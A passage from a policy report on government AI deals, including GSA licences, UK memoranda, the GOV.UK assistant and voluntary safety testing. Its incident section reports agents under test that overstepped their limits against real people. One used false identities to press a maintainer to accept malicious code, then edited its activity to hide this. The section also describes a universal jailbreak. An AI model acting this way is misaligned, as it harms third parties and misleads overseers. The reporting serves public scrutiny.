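Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technology before committing to a long procurement. This is a good argument for the deals, since the models an agency tested could be obsolete before it awarded an ordinary contract. For a few dollars, a department could let its staff compare several leading products on real work and find out which tasks they suit. That experience would make it much easier to write a sensible tender. If the tools proved useless, the department would have lost almost no money.

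Use has grown. Anthropic counts about 500 federal, state and local bodies among Claude's users, and says that weekly users of its government version have risen about eightfold since February. The evidence of benefit is weaker, because nearly all of it comes from the sellers. OpenAI reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, used ChatGPT to review research literature. It says most first reports took under 30 minutes instead of days or months, and 92 percent of the experts taking part reported gains in productivity. Anthropic says a federal security team used its Mythos model to find and fix, in about two days, a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a critical system and that a human test had missed a month earlier.

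The companies chose these examples, which show what the tools can do in favourable conditions, and several involve state governments outside the original deals. In a four-week trial in Utah, 71 percent of developers reported saving at least 20 hours, but only 34 people took part and they estimated their own savings. Checking a first draft may also take up the time saved in writing it.

Official figures count access and savings against list prices, so they are weak evidence of whether the work improved. According to FedScoop, GSA's inspector general found inconsistent product names and part numbers in the purchasing service's catalogue and reporting system. These errors make it harder to work out what agencies bought and at what price, though it is unclear whether they affected the OneGov savings figure.

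The new ChatGPT agreement may produce better evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, and the two will review progress after a year. But the company selling the product will be supplying the data to the agency that negotiated the deal.

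## The UK government's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2025, while GSA was negotiating the price of AI licences, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These were statements of intent and set no prices. DSIT wanted to use the companies' models in public services, attract their investment to Britain and better understand the risks of advanced AI. In June 2025 the government also signed memoranda with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI*, 2025), and Cohere, a Canadian developer (UK government, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities*, 2025). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed only these five in a written answer to Parliament (*Government Departments*, 2026).

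Rishi Sunak's government created DSIT in 2023. In 2024 the new Labour government moved the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the official website GOV.UK; the Central Digital and Data Office; and the Incubator for AI, which builds tools for officials, to the department. DSIT also housed the AI Security Institute, which tests developers' models for dangerous abilities.

### What the two sides agreed

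Anthropic signed first, on 13 February 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the department would explore how AI could help people use government websites. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and covered a wider range of public work. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in December. It is the longest of the three documents and the only one with an end date, 36 months after signature.

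| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore better ways for people to reach "government information and services online" | Find uses in areas such as "justice, defence and security, and education technology" | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; seek to fit Gemini to England's national curriculum |
| Data | Use British "data assets" to advance science | No specific commitment | Identify priorities for "AI-ready datasets", for instance in fusion energy |
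| Infrastructure | Secure "the supply chain for advanced AI" | Explore joining AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | Support automated laboratories |
| Safety work | Continue joint research with the AI Security Institute | Possibly a "new technical information sharing programme" with the institute | "Priority technical access" to its leading models for the institute |
| Status | "Voluntary, not legally binding" | The same | The same |

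None of these promises is binding, so neither side can sue if the other does nothing. Much of the wording is also tentative. OpenAI's help with infrastructure, for example, "may include exploring" a role in the Growth Zones.

The firmest commitment is that British scientists "will receive priority access" to several of Google DeepMind's research tools, including AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA. According to the UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, the company and the department had yet to decide who would get access first.

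Google DeepMind's memorandum also contains safeguards that the other two lack. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in later competitions, and neither side intends to create a conflict of interest over future purchases. The parties may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. Data protection law would require much of this anyway, but the wording is much stricter than that of the eight-page agreement DeepMind's parent company signed with the Royal Free in 2015.

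In its memorandum with Anthropic, the UK government planned to use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models, to understand AI's effects on the economy and inform policy. Officials have few other sources of this kind, but the index covers only Anthropic's customers, and the company decides what to measure and publish. Supplying the data behind a policy gives a developer more political standing than a signing ceremony could.

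DSIT held no competition for the memoranda, because it wasn't buying anything. Competition became an issue when it wanted somebody to build a product.

### The assistant for GOV.UK

The clearest result so far is an AI assistant for GOV.UK. DSIT first advertised the project on 25 March 2025, six weeks after Anthropic signed its memorandum. DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) invited companies to a 30-minute webinar six days later. The department was looking for firms that develop their own large language models. Consultancies and firms that install other companies' AI could join the first tenders only as partners of another firm. The department had already used "two-way partnerships with AI vendors" to learn what their systems could do.

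DSIT's tender, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), was an open competition with a contract value of £0 that ran from 18 August to 12 September. According to techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), the winner would work unpaid for 12 months with a "clear pathway to production deployment", and DSIT would probably buy supporting work from other firms later. techUK, a trade association, encouraged its members to take part but acknowledged that the lack of payment limited who could.

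In late January, Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* that Anthropic had won the tender. Anthropic described the assistant as one of the first major outcomes of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. The department had promised that the memorandum would not prejudice later purchases, and there is no public evidence that the assessors favoured Anthropic. But Anthropic had been working with DSIT, the buyer, on AI in public services for six months before the tender opened, experience a newcomer could not match. By March 2026 DSIT had posted no award notice on the procurement's public page, so outsiders could not check there how many companies had bid.

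The assistant is meant first for people looking for work, and should give them careers advice, help them find training and direct them to the right service. It keeps track of earlier conversations, though users can control what it remembers or opt out. Anthropic's engineers work beside GDS staff so that the government can eventually maintain the system alone. GDS would then no longer depend on the engineers, but it would still depend on Claude unless its staff could connect a different model without rebuilding the service.

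Under the tender's terms, DSIT pays Anthropic nothing for the pilot. The company instead learns how the public uses its model and gains a strong position for the next stage. DSIT originally planned to extend the service to everybody in 2026–27 through national procurements if the pilot proved valuable and workable. Any rival would then be competing with the firm that built the working version, much as Palantir's rivals did in the NHS tender.

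GDS has a more flexible arrangement for GOV.UK Chat, a separate product that its own civil servants are building. According to Lloyd (2025), in *Electronic Government*, GDS accessed Anthropic's models through an existing agreement with Amazon Web Services, which also let it test other suppliers' models. Smaller firms may be getting some of the supporting work. Contracts Finder (2026) lists a £99,000 contract for cloud engineering on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative", which started on 27 January, though its connection to Anthropic's pilot is unclear.

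### Trials, laboratories and investment

OpenAI's memorandum has produced less. In March 2026, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that DSIT had admitted it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum, in reply to a freedom of information request from Valliance, an AI consultancy. The reply covered only DSIT. A few days earlier, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had told Parliament that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation", but did not explain what the work involved.

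Civil servants were using OpenAI's models before the company signed its agreement with the UK government. The government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* noted that the models already powered several of the tools in Humphrey, Whitehall's AI assistant. According to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*, officials using Redbox, a Humphrey tool that summarises and redrafts documents, could choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gives departments little reason to fear losing any one of them.

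Google announced £5 billion for AI infrastructure and research in Britain shortly before President Trump's state visit in September 2025, so the December memorandum cannot have caused that investment, although the government mentioned both in the same press release. The December announcement did add an automated laboratory, due to open in 2026, where robots and AI would search for better superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. OpenAI confirmed in July 2025 that it would enlarge its London office, and Narayan later cited its plan to make the city its largest research centre outside the United States. These are gains for Britain, but nobody has shown that the companies would have gone elsewhere without the memoranda, which contained no financial commitments.

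The developers have taken the same approach to other countries. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with data centres, versions of ChatGPT for their citizens and support for local start-ups. Earlier, in February 2025, it agreed with the Estonian government to provide secondary schools with ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions, beginning with pupils in the 10th and 11th grades. OpenAI promises that, by default, it will not train its models on what people type into that version, but a ministry must also settle how long the company keeps pupils' conversations and who may read them. Anthropic has an agreement with Iceland's education ministry, mainly for teachers, and another with Rwanda. The Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with Anthropic in April. In *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government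 to support prosperity and security*, Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) hoped that Google DeepMind's agreement with the UK would offer "a blueprint for other countries".

### What outsiders could find out

The memoranda are public, unlike most of the Pentagon's AI contracts, but they contain few specifics. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the OpenAI text "very thin on detail", according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. She wanted to know which public data OpenAI could use for training and whether that data would stay in the UK. Martha Dark of Foxglove, the campaign group that had sued over Palantir's early NHS deals, warned that government data would be enormously valuable to OpenAI.

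DSIT has said that "this partnership does not give OpenAI access to government datasets", and a spokesperson added that any later decision would go through the usual processes. That is reassuring about the memorandum itself, but access to data would normally come through a later contract, which the public would need to see.

Ministers were less forthcoming in Parliament. In March 2026 Narayan answered a written question about whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with the three companies. He gave examples of joint work and referred the questioner to the published memoranda, which contain no such deliverables. When asked how many of DSIT's AI memoranda and service agreements were with companies headquartered in the UK, he gave no number and replied that all five firms had a "significant office presence or headquarters" in the country. Google DeepMind is the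 only one of the five headquartered in Britain, but the legal party to its memorandum is Google LLC of California.

In *Government Departments*, Murray (2026) responded to a third question, about the total value of the government's AI contracts and the share going to British firms. The minister gave no total and pointed to the two public databases of contracts worth more than £12,000. A free pilot such as Anthropic's falls below that threshold, and a model that a department uses through Amazon would presumably appear as an Amazon contract. Someone who searched every entry would therefore still miss some of the arrangements that most help a developer gain a foothold in government.

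Lloyd's answer about GOV.UK Chat was a reply to a House of Lords question about whether the government knew, when it chose Anthropic's models, that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. She wrote that GDS had assessed the ethical and legal risks of the models it tested, but did not say whether officials had known about the books.

Freedom of information requests have had mixed results. Valliance's request produced, in one sentence, the most informative fact about the OpenAI memorandum. An earlier request was for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, who had spoken publicly about using the chatbot in his job. DSIT refused in February 2025 (*Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, DSIT, 2025), though it later released some of his official chats. Kyle signed the memorandum with OpenAI five months after the refusal.

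### One department with several jobs

Critics object that one department was responsible for all of these arrangements, each of which might attract little notice on its own. In 2025 DSIT was promoting the three companies as a source of growth, putting their models into public services and hosting the institute that tests those models. It would also have led on any AI bill, and it was responsible for the Information Commissioner's Office, which had investigated the Royal Free.

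A conflict of interest could arise even if everyone behaved properly. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that GDS was about to release to millions of people, the same secretary of state would have to weigh the warning against a launch he or she had promised. Similarly, colleagues of the officials courting a developer's investment would draft any bill that imposed heavy costs on it. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to side with the company on policy.

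So far, that theory has only modest support. DSIT ran no trials under OpenAI's memorandum in the seven months after signing it, and the memorandum did not stop DSIT from choosing Anthropic for GOV.UK. Dependence would be a greater concern if the GOV.UK assistant became a national service built around one company's model. Privacy International recommends that such contracts include strict terms on interoperability and on transferring the service when they end, so that the buyer can leave.

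The government replies first that the agreements will help the economy grow. Kyle argued that Britain needed companies like OpenAI to do more of their work in the country, which would bring well-paid jobs and investment and give Britain some say in how the technology develops. By this reasoning, if a handful of firms make the most capable models, a government that refuses to deal with them will have worse services and less influence.

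Expertise is probably the government's best argument. Narayan told Parliament that, before releasing their models, OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens of problems that the AI Security Institute helped to find. Officials who have tested a model are also better placed to judge whether it is safe to use on GOV.UK, especially if they work in the same department as the people building the service. However, the arrangement that provides this expertise also creates the conflict.

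The government's case on equal treatment is weaker. Kyle promised that British technology companies would get a "fair shot" at contracts "whenever possible". Narayan cited DSIT's AI Commercial Strategy, which is meant to help small British firms and start-ups sell to the state. But the department aimed the first stage of its flagship project at companies with their own large models, because it wanted to test what the most advanced systems could do, and it offered no payment. This choice left most British AI firms hoping for the supporting work.

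Google DeepMind's memorandum addresses conflicts of interest only in relation to future purchases, not testing or legislation, which worry critics more.

### The break-up of the department

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. In the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, ministers explained that technology should run through every department's work. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, a think tank, had complained about, among other things, the department's deference to American technology companies and AI hype. Burnham did not give this as a reason for abolishing DSIT, but the change divided the jobs that critics had wanted to separate.

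| Job that DSIT used to do | Where it went |
|---|---|
| AI strategy and AI use across the civil service | The Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| The AI Security Institute | The same central offices |
| AI investment and infrastructure | The business department |
| GDS, including the GOV.UK pilot, and the Incubator for AI | The culture department, which regained "Digital" in its name |
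| Responsibility for the Information Commissioner's Office | The culture department |

The split separates Anthropic's customer at GOV.UK from the institute that tests Claude. But it puts the institute beside the officials whose job is to spread AI through the civil service, so the tension between adopting AI and testing it remains, now at the centre of government. The institute is also closer to the prime minister, which should help if it has an urgent warning to give, but may make it harder to deliver an unwelcome one to an office that is counting on AI for growth.

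Others thought the break-up created a different problem. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake because DSIT could consider AI as a whole. She noted that Narayan, whom Burnham promoted to attend cabinet, now works across two departments, neither of which runs GDS. Ball worried that Burnham may have divided AI policy so much that nobody can understand it. Companies will have to build new relationships with officials, which may reduce their influence for a while. But a member of Parliament who wants to know what a developer has gained must now question at least three departments.

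Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers had still not assigned a few policy areas nearly two months after the announcement. Google DeepMind's memorandum runs until about December 2028 and names DSIT, which no longer exists. DSIT signed it on behalf of the Crown, so it presumably passes to a successor department.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, but no AI bill has appeared. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, and in November Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come first. The government had signed memoranda with three of the companies such a law would cover before the law slipped behind other priorities. That timing could reflect the developers' influence. It fits equally well with another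 explanation, that ministers may doubt how much a British law could achieve alone when the companies operate worldwide, most of them from the United States. Better evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after a meeting with a developer, or official advice that gave the partnerships as a reason to wait, but no such document has come to light.

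## Government safety testing by agreement with the developers

In the eighth case, the public body asks for access and the developer decides whether to grant it, which reverses the usual positions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced AI models before public release. AISI now sits beside the prime minister's officials, and CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Neither can compel developers to provide models, so both rely on voluntary agreements with companies whose products they may have to criticise.

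### What the agreements give the testers

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their release. It would also work with the companies to study how to measure and reduce risks, and would suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

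The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, and both companies later renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. The 2024 announcement was mostly about safety, whereas NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* emphasised national security and international competition in AI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

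Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. A public chatbot may refuse to help plan a cyberattack, but the refusal doesn't show whether it could help if somebody got around its safeguards. CAISI can also test in classified environments, where evaluators from several agencies can presumably use secret information that a company's own staff may not see. NIST did not announce how long testers get with a model, or whether a developer can object to the publication of results.

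AISI works in a similar way and can switch off developers' filters against cyber misuse. It has published some of its results. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute tested it on hacking puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the model might still fail against a well-defended target.

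Anthropic had already limited the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. The evaluation gave outsiders a second opinion, which was useful because a company that calls its own model too dangerous to release widely is also advertising how capable it is.

### Flaws that developers fixed

In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that was already on sale and could operate websites on a user's behalf. In some circumstances an attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

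The same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. It disguised the harmful exchange in ways that Anthropic's filters missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because a patch for that one disguise would have left others available.

These cases support the British minister's claim that the institute's work had led OpenAI and Anthropic to fix dozens of problems. But both accounts come from the developers, who are more likely to publicise flaws they have fixed than ones they have decided not to fix, and outsiders can't tell how many they have left unfixed.

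### The July 2026 incident

AISI's most serious published finding came partly from its own mistake. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

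In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left instructions and accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

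The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so no model escaped from its test environment. In some runs, a badly written prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. These errors do not explain every violation, because agents also broke the limits in some runs they could have completed properly.

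Outside experts interpreted the incident differently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quoted Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thought that talk of AI "going rogue" obscured the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, took it more seriously because similar behaviour had appeared in several developers' models despite the developers' strong commercial reasons to prevent it. The two views are compatible, since AISI's settings made the behaviour possible but nobody had instructed the agent to invent people.

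AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and published its report a week later. It has since tightened its monitoring and its controls on internet access. On 23 October it published a study of why the model had behaved this way (AISI 2026), and Anthropic published its own investigation of the model, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's report shows that a tester that depends on a developer's goodwill can still publish embarrassing findings about the developer's model.

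In September, between the incident report and those studies, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The timing does not prove that the incident report caused the decision. AISI was rebuilding its test security that summer, which could be an ordinary reason to skip a round, and AISI and Anthropic were evidently still cooperating in October. AISI had no power to require Anthropic to submit the model.

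### What the law requires

No statute establishes CAISI, although some members of Congress have drafted bills to give it a firmer basis, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, separate from his order that month on military AI. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners".

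The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order gives the main role to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, while the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, is only consulted. The NSA belongs to the department that had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier, so Anthropic would show unreleased models to part of a department it was suing.

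California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but not to submit models to a government tester. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Some proposals go much further. On the day the order appeared, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, The Decoder reported. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set hazard levels for AI, much as it does for nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside the companies. Neither proposal is law, and Britain has also not legislated.

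The European Union does have binding powers. Its *AI Act* requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the powers are too new to have much of a record.

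| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | *AI Act* |
| If a developer refuses access | No power to insist | No power to insist | Can demand access and impose fines |
| If it finds a serious danger | Can warn the developer and other officials | Can warn the developer and other officials | Can restrict or withdraw the model in the EU |

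### A block from outside the agreements

The US government soon showed that it could stop a model by other means. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Officials had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order, according to sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Administration officials said that experts at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

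On 12 June Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend access to both models for everyone who was not a US national, and it switched them off for all customers. The order came from the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. The government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of US export-control powers in this way. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. By October Anthropic was again listing Fable 5 among its generally released models.

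This suggests that American testers do not depend only on goodwill. CAISI cannot block a release, but a developer that refuses to cooperate now has to consider how the rest of the government might respond. Lawyers writing on Mondaq thought that taking part might become close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a developer's reputation. That pressure may lead developers to submit more models for testing. But a company cannot easily predict or challenge an order that rests on an unpublished standard, and the public cannot tell whether the danger justified it. Britain has used no comparable pressure, and Anthropic faced no known penalty for leaving AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 release.

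### Short tests and private results

Testers may get too little time to find out what a model can do. In AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, the model's performance was still improving as its budget reached 100 million tokens per task, the largest tested. A shorter test, or one with fewer tokens, would have underestimated it. The US order's 30 days is a maximum, and a developer can offer less. The order's threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model mainly useful for making biological weapons might not meet it.

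The public sees even less than the testers do. A week after the June order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue its work inside government. Some officials thought the order assigned work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

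The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure models or report the results. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that only participating companies would see the framework, which left other companies, researchers and allied governments to guess what it contained. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

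Some of this secrecy makes sense because a published hacking test would tell developers what to train for and might teach attackers something. But the government could publish the rules for confidentiality, conflicts of interest and the choice of trusted partners without revealing the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, assess the method. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, so they could assess it without making the tests public.

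### What the developers gain

A developer that takes part gets skilled security testing at little cost, and learns which abilities worry officials before they write rules about them. CAISI is the industry's official "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI, so regular participants know whom to contact. They can also influence the tests. Microsoft said it would develop shared datasets and workflows with government scientists for testing its models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026) pointed out that the technical standards and risk thresholds that companies help define now could later become formal requirements.

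Developers' influence over the tests may also be useful to the public, because developers know a lot about how to test their own models. It becomes a problem if the tests concentrate on dangers companies can already control. Outsiders could spot such a bias only if the government published its testing methods.

Under the June order, developers also help the government choose the trusted partners that receive early access to a covered model. For a bank or a software company, a few weeks' head start in finding its own security flaws could be valuable, and there are no public criteria for choosing the partners.

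Finally, a developer can say that government experts examined its model. Customers may take this as approval even when the testers have published nothing and had no power to object. Four of the five companies with CAISI agreements also have deals for the Pentagon's classified networks (Anthropic is the exception), and three have memoranda with the British government. A reputation for passing official checks could help them win other government work.

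People also move between the government and the developers. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US institute when it signed the 2024 agreements, later joined Anthropic. In 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI but forced him out within days, according to news reports. Few people understand these models well enough to test them, so some of this movement is unavoidable. Burns's removal shows that a link to a developer can count against an official.

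In return, developers hand over valuable unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and have to trust the testers to protect those models. The July incident gave developers a reason to ask how well AISI could protect them.

### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said their researchers had made the discoveries separately in recent months while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to move to different algorithms. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

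The companies took the findings to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to the new standards and referred to the discoveries. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that the companies also brought forward their own move, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

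The private channel was useful because it let the government issue a warning without revealing the companies' methods. If the companies had published those methods, attackers could have used them before banks, hospitals and governments had replaced the vulnerable algorithms.

The companies were not generally secretive. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The December findings were more dangerous, which is a good reason for treating them differently.

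But the public has to take much of the December statement on trust. The companies named no algorithms, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. A hospital deciding which of its systems to replace first would need more detail, which the companies had and it did not. The two companies, which supply AI to the US government, had also helped it decide what to tell everyone else.

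In the same statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They may be right, but they have a commercial interest in the argument, and few outsiders have seen the evidence needed to judge how dangerous this research is.

The companies' own researchers found the weaknesses, and there is no public sign that their agreements with CAISI required them to report them. The agreements let officials examine a model, but examining it would not necessarily reveal what a company had already discovered with it. If either company had kept its finding secret, the testers might never have known to ask about it.

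## Whether partnerships weaken oversight, and the rules meant to prevent it

In most of the eight cases, officials learnt much of what they knew about a system from the company that built it. Critics fear that such closeness leads to regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes capture as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. Some economists use the word more broadly. One definition quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That would include a company sending a sensible letter about a badly drafted rule, if the rule changed as a result. The narrower definition is more useful here, but capture in that sense is harder to prove because it requires establishing what would have been better for the public.

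### Four routes

An official who learns about a model mainly from its developer may come to see its risks as the developer does. This can happen without anyone lying, because the company chooses what to measure and what to show. Britain's plan to use Anthropic's own usage data to inform economic policy carries this risk.

A regulator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and one who used to work there may still be loyal to it or share its outlook without noticing.

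Dependence on a supplier can restrain even officials who distrust the company. A health service that uses one company's platform to plan its operations will hesitate to punish that company.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that lawmakers know little or nothing about a new technology at first, so whoever describes the problem to them can decide what the rules will address before anyone drafts them. Both campaigners and companies do this. Established firms can then steer the rules towards duties that their smaller rivals cannot afford.

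A developer can influence policy by publishing research, hiring former officials and lobbying, even if it supplies nothing to the state. Showing that a developer has influence therefore doesn't show that a partnership caused it.

### What researchers have measured

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence American policy. The channels they mentioned most often were agenda-setting (15 experts), advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10), management of information (9), the status that companies enjoy (7) and influence on the media (7). Public contracts were not among these six. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. These are expert opinions, and the study does not trace any rule back to a company's influence.

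A larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), checked one channel directly, using public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers discarded short submissions and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited, and checked the model's accuracy against a sample they had labelled by hand.

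Business comments contained less evidence than those of any other organised group, the opposite of what would be expected if companies captured regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many at the same length. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as individual companies, so businesses may leave the more formal arguments to their associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities, though the business figure rests on only 117 citations.

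These results count against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators. The results are much weaker evidence about partnerships, because a developer whose engineers work inside a department can explain its views there without filing a comment. It is also unclear how much comments affect final rules. Tran and colleagues cite research by Yackee and others that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

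### Advantages carried into public life

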